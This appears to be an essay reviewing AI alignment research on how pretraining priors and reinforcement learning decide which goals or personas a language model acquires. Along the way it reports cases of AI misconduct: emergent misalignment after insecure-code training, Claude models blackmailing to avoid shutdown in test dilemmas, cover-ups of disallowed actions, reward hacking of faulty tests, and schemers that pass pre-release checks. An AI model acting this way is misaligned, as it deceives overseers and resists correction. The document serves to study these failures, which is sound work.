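The numbers in this example and its table are made up. Suppose pretraining leaves three candidates: a careful programmer with probability 0.98, and a malicious one and a careless one with probability 0.01 each. In a training example, the Assistant inserts a security flaw that nobody asked for. The careful programmer would do this with probability 0.001, the malicious one with probability 0.5 and the careless one with probability 0.2. Multiplying each candidate's two probabilities gives 0.00098, 0.005 and 0.002, and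 dividing each product by their sum gives the third column of the table. The last two columns show what happens if the prompt asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security.

| Persona | Prior | After unrequested insecure code | Chance of complying with a request for it | After requested insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 12% | 90% | 97.9% |
| Malicious | 1% | 63% | 95% | 1.1% |
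| Careless | 1% | 25% | 90% | 1.0% |

A single flaw that the user didn't request makes the malicious programmer the most likely of the three characters. If the user did request the flaw, the same code barely changes how likely each character is, because all three would probably have written it.

The formula also covers the cases that worry identifiability theorists. For two personas $A$ and $B$, it gives

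$$\frac{P(A \mid x,y)}{P(B \mid x,y)} = \frac{P(y \mid x,A)}{P(y \mid x,B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

If $A$ and $B$ are equally likely to give every response that training reinforces, the first fraction on the right-hand side is always 1 and the odds never change. Suppose a pretrained model controls the walker in the corridor, and "reach the coin" starts out 20 times as plausible as "reach the right end" because stories contain more characters who seek treasure than characters who seek a right-hand wall. A million training runs with the coin on the right leave the odds at 20 to 1. If networks learn this way, pretraining does settle what an ambiguous training environment leaves open.

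### From insecure code to broad misbehaviour

The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* recounts that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer coding requests with insecure code, without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to code, these models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not, and in the original tests, neither did models trained on the same insecure code with prompts in which the user requested it for a legitimate purpose.

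That last comparison is the most informative because the two groups of models learned to produce identical code and only the prompts differed, as in the last columns of the table. Developers now use this effect in inoculation prompting, where they add to the training prompts a statement that makes an unwanted behaviour acceptable. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, not to bully.

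In a later experiment on what they call weird generalization, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then claimed that the United States has 38 states, as if it were living in the nineteenth century. Using old bird names and otherwise talking like a modern assistant would also have fit the training data, but in pretraining text, people who use such names tend to be from the past.

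Marks and colleagues describe work on GPT-4o that found an internal feature (a recurring pattern of activity) that became more active in emergently misaligned copies of the model. The same feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening the feature, so it played a causal role. Marks and colleagues warn, though, that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case current tools would make inheritance look more important than it is.

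The account can explain too much after the fact. Plenty of programmers write insecure code through ignorance. If the careless programmer in the example had started at 20%, with the malicious one still at 1% and the careful one at 79%, the same training example would have produced an 87% chance of carelessness and only an 11% chance of malice. Someone who assumed those numbers would have predicted a sloppy model, and could have counted that result as a success for the persona selection model too. The direction of change is a firmer prediction, because a malicious programmer is more likely than the average candidate to write such code, so malice becomes more likely in both versions. To predict the size of the change, researchers would have to measure the probabilities the pretrained model assigns to each kind of programmer, and commit to a forecast before fine-tuning.

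### Personas that depend on the prompt

The character that training selects can vary between conversations. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and 80% were safe dishes without fish. They asked the model general questions and sea-themed versions of them. It never gave misaligned answers to the general versions but sometimes did to the sea-themed ones, including in 8.7% of replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of replies to one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

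The persona formula can accommodate this if the candidates include characters whose behaviour depends on context. Take 100 of these recipes, 20 poisoned and 80 safe. A plainly malicious cook who poisons half of all dishes would produce that pattern with probability $0.5^{100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. A cook who poisons half of all fish dishes and one in a thousand others would produce it with probability $0.5^{20} \times 0.999^{80}$, or about $9 \times 10^{-7}$. Even if pretraining made this strange cook a billion times less plausible than the malicious one, the strange cook would be about $10^{15}$ times more plausible given the recipes. The training data therefore outweighed the prior on which dishes to poison. The recipes didn't cover boredom or money, so the model's older associations could still influence its behaviour on those subjects.

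Training on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations had a similar result. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1. When the prompt resembled the coding data, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3% at 90% insecure code, and still 22.3% and 31.2% at 20%. A developer who tested these models only with ordinary questions would have concluded that the helpful conversations had prevented the misalignment.

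Models trained with inoculation prompting can also still misbehave under some prompts. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt had a similar classroom framing. The rate for GPT-4o was only about 0.3%. Copies of GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers under either kind of prompt, so the framing alone did not cause the misalignment. In another experiment, the inoculation prompt stated that the model was malicious. After training, even some harmless instructions to be honest or direct made the model misbehave, though they had no such effect on the original model.

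Training led to fewer misaligned answers when the model had written the training answers itself. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, under a prompt that told it to. When they repeated that prompt in a later test, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had. This fits the persona account, because a response that the prompt already makes likely is weak evidence that the model's character is different from what it seemed. But training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B, one of the other models they tested.

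The trained models do not seem to update as an ideal reasoner would. One unrequested flaw raised the probability of the malicious programmer from 1% to 63%, and a second would raise it to 86%. Thousands should make malice practically certain, yet most of the models' answers stayed acceptable. A malicious character may often give harmless answers, or similar examples may count for much less under gradient descent than independent evidence would. It is harder to explain why, on some individual questions, misaligned answers became less common as the share of insecure code rose. The researchers trained extra copies and found that this was not noise. The idea that training updates a distribution over characters seems to be a useful approximation, but nobody can yet predict its errors.

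### What transferred in Claude's training

Developers who want to train a good character often find that what they teach doesn't generalize far enough, the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which a narrow lesson spreads much too far. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of this problem. It describes how Anthropic changed its safety training after Claude 4 models misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, including one in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

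The researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, or the bad behaviour might have spread from training on other tasks. The third explanation, which they favour, is that the safety training left a gap that the pretraining prior filled. Claude 4's safety training was almost all chat, while the dilemmas required the model to act through software tools. They suspect that Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction. In a version about sabotaging research, the model behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude, as one would expect if safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character.

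They then tried several ways of retraining Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over dilemmas about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
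| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second row is surprising because most of the misbehaviour survived even though every example showed an AI turning down a temptation very similar to those in the test. Examples of advice to users worked far better, although in those conversations a person faced the dilemma and the AI used no tools. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why), misbehaviour rose to 19%.

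Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, whereas the model trained on advice did best on them. Among production models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such dilemmas. So a model could score near zero on the test even if its character had changed very little.

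Another experiment tried to change the prior directly. Before teaching a pretrained model to chat, the researchers trained it on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was about blackmail. This fits the view that expectations about AI characters guide behaviour where safety training is limited. It doesn't prove that science fiction caused the original problem, since a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The model also didn't fully adopt the character. It gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, and this gap remained in Opus 4.5.

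Jack Lindsey, who helped write the persona selection model, has since written in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect only a narrow range of situations. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Whatever character post-training had selected did not reliably govern what those systems did.

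### When better stories made little difference

A direct test at another company had less success. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported an experiment on a model similar to o4-mini. The researchers made three versions of one pretrained model. They trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and the third on neither. This kind of training is called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and post-training. The researchers then taught all three versions to reason through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and related questions. They left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

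On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, however, the version trained on documents about good AIs scored about the same as the one trained on documents about bad AIs. On a test of concern for human well-being, the version with the bad examples scored higher. Both did at least as well as the version with no extra documents, so OpenAI suggested that training on any documents about alignment may matter more than whether the AIs in them turn out good or bad. In tests where the models acted as agents, the average differences disappeared.

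This result counts against a simple version of the persona account, under which more villains in the training text should produce a more villainous Assistant. It contradicts *Teaching Claude Why* less than it first appears to, because blackmail was one of the two chat tests on which the good and bad documents had clearly different effects, and the good documents led to better behavior there. A blackmail scenario resembles fiction, so fiction may be a good guide to a model's behavior there but a poor guide to what it does with an impossible coding task.

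The training differed as well. Anthropic's documents described a particular character, Claude, along with its reasons and inner life, while OpenAI's recounted decisions by assorted fictional AIs. Anthropic found that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but that stage rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers. No experiment has yet combined Anthropic's documents with OpenAI's post-training, so it is unclear which difference matters most. OpenAI adds that its 340 million tokens may have been too few.

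### How much of the system is the Assistant?

All of this assumes that an AI system's goals are the Assistant's goals. Marks and colleagues leave that open and describe a range of views. The "operating system" view, at one end, is that the network is a neutral simulator and only the simulated character wants anything. The "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster and at the other end, is that the network has alien aims of its own and plays the Assistant because that serves them. If the shoggoth view is right, a prior over human-like characters is little help in predicting what the system will do once playing the Assistant no longer serves the network's aims.

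The "router" view falls between these. It holds that post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. Marks and colleagues give an example with two characters: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the system to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The system could learn to play a lying Alice, or to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, because Bob really doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, but the system as a whole still deceives its users. An auditor who looked inside the network for signs of a lying character might find none.

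They give two arguments for expecting the Assistant to account for most goal-directed behaviour. The first is that post-training may mainly bring out abilities the network learned in pretraining. The second is that a network that can already simulate people pursuing goals can use that ability to fit the post-training data, and gradient descent tends to reuse what the network has already learned. They compare this to evolution, which adapted one pattern of forelimb bones for many purposes instead of starting afresh. Both arguments are about inductive bias, so formal models that assume a blank learner can't account for them.

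Their own experiments don't decide between the views. In one, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a message written in a user's voice, so the Assistant wasn't speaking. The user was about to flip a coin that would assign Claude either a pleasant probability puzzle or a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued with the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over 50 variants, the finished model consistently favoured the outcome Claude would prefer, while the pretrained model it came from usually stayed near 50%.

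A pure text predictor should have no preference about how the coin lands, so post-training changed more than the Assistant's dialogue. On the shoggoth view, the network itself has acquired the preference. On the operating system view, the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. The network may also have learned to predict stories in which things turn out as the Assistant would like. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but the coin result can't distinguish between them.

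### Does more reinforcement learning weaken the prior?

Networks can learn to pursue goals without any human text. Programs that started from random weights, with no personas to draw on, became superhuman at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone. A sufficiently long and unusual post-training stage might likewise give a language model goals that don't come from a persona, as Marks and colleagues accept. They report that the persona selection model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers greatly expanded post-training, but this is an impression, not a measurement. They think it could become much less useful, for example if AIs learn to run hundreds of factories at once, a job for which no human character is a good model.

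The direct evidence is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. OpenAI found that further reinforcement learning affected alignment scores more than its documents did, except on the questions closest to those documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved as the models trained on mathematics and code. But Højmark and colleagues found that capability training made o3 side with its grader much more often.

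Reinforcement learning could weaken pretraining's influence in two ways. It could build new goal-directed machinery outside any persona, in which case the persona selection model would fail. Or the persona selection model could remain correct while rewards supply strong evidence for a worse character. Suppose the careful programmer starts out 98 times as plausible as a cheat, and a coding environment rewards solutions that a cheat is twice as likely to produce. Seven such solutions multiply the odds by $2^7 = 128$, making the cheat more plausible. So even if a prior would permanently favour one of two equally rewarded goals, slightly higher rewards for the other may quickly overturn that preference. Kutasov and colleagues similarly concede that they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating.

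This distinction affects what developers should do. If rewards are selecting a worse character, developers can fix the rewards or use inoculation prompts to change what the rewarded behaviour implies. If training is building something other than a character, better stories and reasons may not change it.

### What a strong prior cannot guarantee

A defender of the formal models can accept nearly all of this. A strong prior is valuable because it makes some agents much more likely than others, but the indifference assumption fails only if developers can rule out the bad ones. In the corridor, odds of 20 to 1 still leave about a 5% chance of the wrong goal. Language models also give every possible text a nonzero probability, so it would be odd if the prior probability of an unwanted character were zero.

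The prior may not favour the intended character. Pretraining text contains many menacing AIs, and Marks and colleagues note that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make paperclips, a stock goal in stories about AI takeover. Some traits developers want, such as being comfortable with being switched off or working alongside thousands of copies of oneself, have few precedents in human writing. Developers have to write those precedents themselves, as Anthropic did.

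The prior is also hard to determine. Behavioural tests can't show how likely pretraining made a careful assistant relative to one that is careful only where somebody has tested it, so pretraining has the same identifiability problem as later training. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge the practical consequence, that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on their dilemmas does not guarantee safety in every situation.

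The odds formula suggests a weaker guarantee that might be provable. If an unwanted persona starts out at most one thousandth as plausible as the intended one, and no training example is more likely under the unwanted persona, then its odds never exceed one in a thousand, however long training lasts. Both conditions are hard to meet. Emergent misalignment shows how easily ordinary-looking data can violate the second. Checking the first would require a way to measure how much probability a pretrained model assigns to a character that behaves well only when observed.

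## Theories built around how networks are trained

Developers need a theory of what training favours before they can predict which goal a network will learn. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann made an early attempt in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024). They complained that most arguments about misaligned AI relied on abstract concepts from classical AI, and based their own on pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They expected models trained this way to exploit flaws in the feedback when the models predicted that supervisors wouldn't notice. They called their reasoning "pre-formal", and it gave no way to calculate how likely one goal was compared with another, though later theories come closer to doing so.

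### Motives that get themselves selected

The AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris published the behavioral selection model on 4 December 2025. The model divides a network into "cognitive patterns", which are computations that affect its actions in some contexts. A pattern's influence is how much the network's actions depend on it. One could measure this by switching the pattern off and seeing how much the action probabilities change. Training selects the patterns whose influence it increases. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to lead to a particular result.

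Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a second network that judges the answer. In their causal graph, arrows run from the agent's actions to the passed tests and the score, from both of these to the reward, and from the reward to influence after deployment. Further arrows run from that influence to its long-term consequences. A motivation does well if the actions it favours lead to more influence after deployment. Three kinds do as well as possible:

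- **Fitness-seekers** want reward, influence after deployment, or something else closely tied to being selected.
- **Schemers** want a consequence of having influence, such as a world with more paperclips.
- **Mixtures of narrow motivations** want things that lead to reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, in whatever proportions earn the most.

To compare these with the motivation the developer intended, suppose each task has ten tests, one of which is faulty and accepts only a wrong answer. Suppose also that the reward model gives up to five points, one of them for an overconfident summary.

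| Motivation | Tests passed | Reward-model score | Total | Likely behaviour when nobody is grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the user's instructions | 9 | 4 | 13 | Follows instructions |
| Mixture: pass tests and sound impressive | 10 | 5 | 15 | Depends on the mixture |
| Get reward | 10 | 5 | 15 | Unclear, as there is no reward to get |
| Gain power later | 10 | 5 | 15 | Tries to gain power if it looks safe |

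The intended motivation earns less reward than the other three because the reward is flawed. Those three earn equal reward, although they could lead to very different behaviour after deployment. So the model drops the indifference assumption for motivations that earn different rewards, but the original ambiguity returns among those that earn the most.

To choose between motivations that selection favours equally, one needs what Mallen and Shlegeris call an implicit prior, which covers everything besides selection that makes a motivation more or less likely. They list pretraining, simplicity, the speed of the reasoning involved and the number of goals that could motivate scheming. Carlsmith weighed several of the same considerations, but their model doesn't measure any of them. The model also defines motivation so broadly that even "put a closing bracket after an opening one" counts. Some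 collection of motivations therefore fits any behaviour, just as some utility function does.

The model is more informative about what happens when developers test an AI before release. If they credibly offer it a high reward for doing something harmful, an AI that wants reward should accept. An AI that wants influence after deployment should refuse, because it expects the developers to retrain or discard an AI that accepts. Such tests select against reward-seekers, but competent schemers may pass them along with AIs that have the intended motivation.

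Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model fits badly if training is strongly path-dependent. For example, early penalties might teach an AI to avoid a certain way of cheating, and it might never try a subtler version that would have earned more reward. Their graph shows one episode of training, so it can't represent a long history in which each update depends on the last. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen adds that the original left out an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of its motivations. Much of human motivation comes from culture rather than evolutionary selection, and Mallen expects something similar once AIs can remember more and communicate better. In a later post, Mallen argues that an AI with mostly benign motivations could develop dangerous ones during deployment, and considers this the most plausible near-term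 route to consistently hostile behaviour.

### How reward overcomes a prior

The two parts of the behavioral selection model combine neatly when training penalises distance from the starting model, as developers often arrange. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the starting model acts on motivation $i$, $p_i$ the probability after training, and $r_i$ the average reward for acting on it. Training then maximises

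$$\sum_i p_i r_i \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The second sum is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the final probabilities move away from the original ones. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one motivation to another makes no difference, so $r_i - \frac{1}{\beta}\ln(p_i/q_i)$ must be the same for every motivation. Rearranging gives

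$$p_i \;\propto\; q_i\, e^{\beta r_i}.$$

The final probability is therefore proportional to the prior multiplied by an exponential function of the reward. Suppose instruction-following has a prior of 0.9 and earns 0.8, because the tests are sometimes faulty, while test-passing has a prior of 0.1 and earns 1.0. The odds in favour of instruction-following are $9e^{-0.2\beta}$:

| $\beta$ | Instruction-following | Test-passing |
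|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 11 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 14% | 86% |
| 40 | 0.3% | 99.7% |

The effect of the reward is exponential, so it outweighs a strong prior fairly quickly. But if both motivations earned 1.0, instruction-following would stay at 90% for every $\beta$, because the prior alone determines the outcome in an ambiguous training environment.

The table assumes that the model acts on the same motivation in every task. If the model can instead recognise faulty tests, and instruction-following earns 1 on the 80% of tasks with sound tests and 0 on the other 20%, the formula applies to each kind of task separately. At $\beta = 11$, instruction-following stays at 90% where the tests are sound and falls to about 0.015% where they are faulty. The model then has a mixture of narrow motivations. Its average behaviour looks fairly good, with instruction-following in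 72% of tasks, even though it reliably tends to cheat whenever cheating earns more reward.

In practice, the penalty also applies to a model's text, not its motivations, so replacing one motivation with another that would produce the same text does not increase the penalty. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes an experiment in which Sid Black and colleagues trained open models on programming contests. The penalty made the models' written reasoning unfaithful, possibly because a model can keep its reasoning close to the original text while its actions change. The models consistently learned to cheat, but wider misalignment appeared in only some models and runs, so the reward determined the cheating much more reliably than the motivations behind it.

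### Why a rare motive may never take off

The same formula describes a simple kind of selection without a penalty, in which the odds between two motivations change at a constant percentage rate set by the difference in their rewards. Here $\beta$ is the amount of training. By this formula, a very small prior only delays a more rewarding motivation. A motivation that starts with a probability of one in a million needs about six times as much training to reach 50% as one that starts at one in ten.

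Ordinary policy gradients put rare motivations at a much greater disadvantage, because they can reinforce a motivation only when the model acts on it. In the simplest case, where training adjusts one number for each of two motivations, the log-odds change at a rate of $2p(1-p)$ times the difference in reward. The motivation that starts at one in a million then needs about 75,000 times as much training as the one that starts at one in ten. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, by the research group Geodesic, illustrates "rich-get-richer dynamics" like these. They may explain why a model can finish training without discovering a form of cheating that would have earned high reward. A prior can therefore have more lasting effects than the formula suggests, if the unwanted behaviour is rare enough at the start.

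*Physics of RL*, a forum post from early 2026, examines when a model that sometimes reasons about its reward will start to do so habitually. In the post's toy model, each attempt at a task uses either such reasoning or skills specific to that task. Both approaches improve with use, and what a model learns in one environment can transfer to others. Reasoning about reward becomes habitual in this toy model if it starts out more effective than the task-specific skills or improves faster.

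Training in more environments helps reward-seeking if what it learns in one environment transfers well to others. Working out what the grader rewards is useful across coding tasks, whereas a trick for one task may be useless in the next. In the simulations, a greater variety of environments could offset a lower prior for reward-seeking, and the boundary at which it did so was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

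This prediction is definite, and it is worrying because developers deliberately train on varied tasks. The post reports only simulations, but it proposes measuring each quantity in experiments with small language models. It also acknowledges some unrealistic assumptions, including that skills learned without thinking about reward do not help a model that does think about it. One commenter would also account for how hard skills are to acquire, which could favour either side. Reward-seeking might be easier to acquire than the many separate skills it would replace, or it might depend on those skills and add nothing.

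### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory offers a way to calculate part of the prior from the network itself. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed it for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, as they do in neural networks. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates all of them on the data. After $n$ data points, the free energy of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of the evidence for that region, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. For a region around a good solution,

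$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is the solution's average loss and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures its effective complexity.

A network with a single weight $w$ shows what $\lambda$ means. Suppose the loss rises as $w^2$ near one solution and as $w^4$ near another, so it is much flatter around the second. After $n$ data points, the data have largely ruled out weights with a loss above roughly $1/n$. With 10,000 data points, this leaves weights within about 0.01 of the first solution and within about 0.1 of the second. The remaining range is about ten times as wide around the second solution, although both solutions fit the data perfectly. $\lambda$ is 1/2 for the first solution and 1/4 for the second. In general, $\lambda$ is lower when more of the weights can vary without harming performance.

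If two solutions have the same loss, the $nL$ terms cancel and the odds in favour of the simpler one are approximately

$$e^{(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\log n} = n^{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}.$$

If two solutions fit the data equally well but their complexities differ by 2, then 10,000 data points favour the simpler one by about 100 million to 1.

Singular learning theory conflicts with the persona formula, in which ambiguous data never change the odds. The formula gives each persona a fixed chance of producing each response, while singular learning theory considers a neighbourhood of slightly different networks around each solution. More data eliminate the less accurate neighbours, and this happens faster around the more complex solution. So even if the intended goal is the most likely at first, training on more data of the same ambiguous kind could favour a simpler rival.

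### When a simpler solution beats a better one

The formula also allows a simple solution to win while it has a *higher* loss. Let $\Delta L$ be the simpler solution's disadvantage in loss and $\Delta\lambda$ its advantage in complexity. It remains the more probable one as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L}.$$

If $\Delta\lambda = 2$ and $\Delta L = 0.01$, the simple but wrong goal remains ahead up to about 1,460 data points. If $\Delta L$ is only 0.001, it remains ahead up to about 19,800. This could explain the maze games in which Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained networks on levels that only rarely distinguished the right goal from the wrong one. The rarer the distinguishing levels are, the less reward the wrong goal loses on average, and the longer it can remain ahead.

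In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) apply this to alignment. They imagine training data that specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that no other behaviour achieves as low a loss. The intended behaviour may still require a network to represent many rules, exceptions and moral distinctions, and a shortcut that works nearly as well may be much simpler. With limited data, learning could favour the shortcut. Unlike Lemma 1, this argument does not rely on an ambiguous environment.

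They argue that the intended solution will often be the more complex one, but they don't measure $\lambda$ for either solution. The amount of data also matters a great deal. With a trillion data points, a loss advantage of one millionth outweighs a disadvantage in $\lambda$ of up to about 36,000. That difference might be enormous or trivial, since $\lambda$ could in principle be in the billions for a network with a trillion weights.

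In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning. They replaced the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's return and the best possible return, and gave each setting of the weights a probability proportional to its prior times $e^{-n \times \text{regret}}$. This has the same form as the prior-and-reward formula. They proved that the trade-off between accuracy and complexity still holds under certain conditions, which are met in a deterministic environment where the best policy is attainable. From this they predicted that training would move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret, with $\lambda$ rising at each step.

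They tested this in a simplified version of the game with cheese in the corner. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about 40% of runs and anywhere on the grid in the rest. The networks first learned to move up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. Many then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, they learned to go straight to the cheese. Across 25 networks, the average estimates of $\lambda$ for these stages were 28, 126 and 329, so complexity rose as predicted. Stopping training at the middle stage would have produced a competent network with the wrong goal.

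The theory did less well at predicting which stages would occur. When the cheese was away from the corner more often and the discount was close to 1, the networks skipped the middle stage. The three stages also had different regrets, so the experiment tested the trade-off between regret and complexity but did not test cases where two goals earn exactly the same reward.

### Choosing between two rules that both fit

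Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested a case where two rules fit the training data equally well. They trained small neural networks to classify strings of brackets as correctly nested, like "(())", or not, like "(()". The training data left out strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Only a network that checks the nesting classifies the omitted strings correctly.

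Wang and Murfet wanted to change which rule the networks learned without showing them any string that the two rules classify differently. They took networks that had learned each rule and estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change $\lambda$ for that rule. They then generated more examples of the types whose effects on the two rules differed most. For example, some strings were properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. These strings are invalid under both rules, but adding them raised $\lambda$ for the nesting rule and hardly changed it for the counting rule.

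They trained 100 new networks on each set of data:

| Training data | Average accuracy on the strings left out |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With strings chosen to make nesting more complex | 0.4% |
| With strings chosen to make counting more complex | 49.7% |

In the second row, all 100 networks learned to count. The same two rules fitted the training data in every row, so an account that considers only which rules fit can't explain the differences between rows. The theory correctly predicted the direction of both differences.

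The added strings in the last row were meant to raise $\lambda$ for the counting rule, but they lowered it for both rules, and by much more for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that their method, which assumes very small changes to the data, may fail for changes this large.

The original data also produced some networks of each kind. A Bayesian learner with that much data should give almost all its probability to one rule unless the two values of $\lambda$ were very close. Gradient descent instead moves a single network along one path, and the rule it reached depended on the random seed and the order of the examples. Wang and Murfet describe the link between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as a hypothesis, and Elliott and colleagues call characterising it precisely an open challenge. Standard Bayesian learning from a fixed set of data also gives the same answer whatever order the data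 come in. So singular learning theory can't explain the effects of training order in the maze or in OLMo without an added account of how networks move between solutions.

The method requires example networks that follow each rule, which are easy to produce for brackets. A developer worried about a language model may not know what the rival goal is, let alone have a model that pursues it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) addresses the theory for much larger networks, but more computing power alone would not supply the missing examples.

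### Inferring motives from several kinds of evidence

Researchers could try to infer motives from the finished model instead of predicting them from training. Behaviour alone can't distinguish motives that lead to the same actions, so they would need other evidence. Ngo and colleagues offer a definition that shows what to look for inside a network. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it represents outcomes and predictions about which actions would lead to them, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will lead to certain favoured outcomes. A network can meet this definition without a separate component that stores its goal, but a probe that can locate the goal square isn't enough to show that it does.

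In one proposal, inverse constitution learning, researchers would reconstruct the priorities a model actually follows, rather than write a constitution for it to follow. They would draw on the model's behaviour, its explanations of that behaviour and its internal activity. They might find, for example, that the model's tendency to help gives way to its tendency to avoid harm, and then predict the point at which this happens in new situations. A ranking of priorities is more useful than a list of traits because researchers can use it to predict how the model will handle conflicts that nobody has tested.

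Each kind of evidence has its own weakness. A scheming model would probably give explanations that sound like an honest model's. Internal activity may show what a model represents but not how it uses that information. Some motives may also have no short description in English, just as a list of grammatical habits doesn't fully capture an author's style.

Interventions can help because motives that predict the same behaviour under normal conditions may predict different behaviour once researchers change something. In the o3 experiment, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed its grader rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes how they validated the method. They compared how often two copies of a model with opposite beliefs about the grader used a certain coding style. The difference was 86 percentage points for a version of GPT-OSS-120B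 that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. They also trained three models to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

These checks are valuable because the researchers knew the right answers in advance. But motives that researchers deliberately train into a model may be easier to detect than those that arise by accident. The method also can't show whether a model wants reward for its own sake. Researchers might test for this by offering the model reward for admitting to bad behaviour. But *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responded to nearly any such test by speculating at length about what the testers wanted it to think, so almost any interpretation would have fitted the results.

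### Which theories made predictions?

A theory that explains known results is useful, but it deserves more confidence if it also predicts results that could have come out differently. The table includes two theories from earlier sections, latent policy gradients and the persona selection model. "No history" is the premise that the order of training doesn't matter.

| Theory | Input | Prediction | Tests so far | Formal premise dropped |
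|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral selection model | Causal graph of selection, and a prior | Which motivations gain influence | Fits the growth of reward-seeking in o3 but did not uniquely predict it | Indifference |
| Prior-and-reward formula | Priors, rewards and strength of the penalty | Final share of each motivation | A mathematical result for ideal training; untested here for motives | Indifference |
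| *Physics of RL* | Initial skills, learning speeds and transfer between tasks | Varied tasks favour reward-seeking | Simulations only | Indifference and no history |
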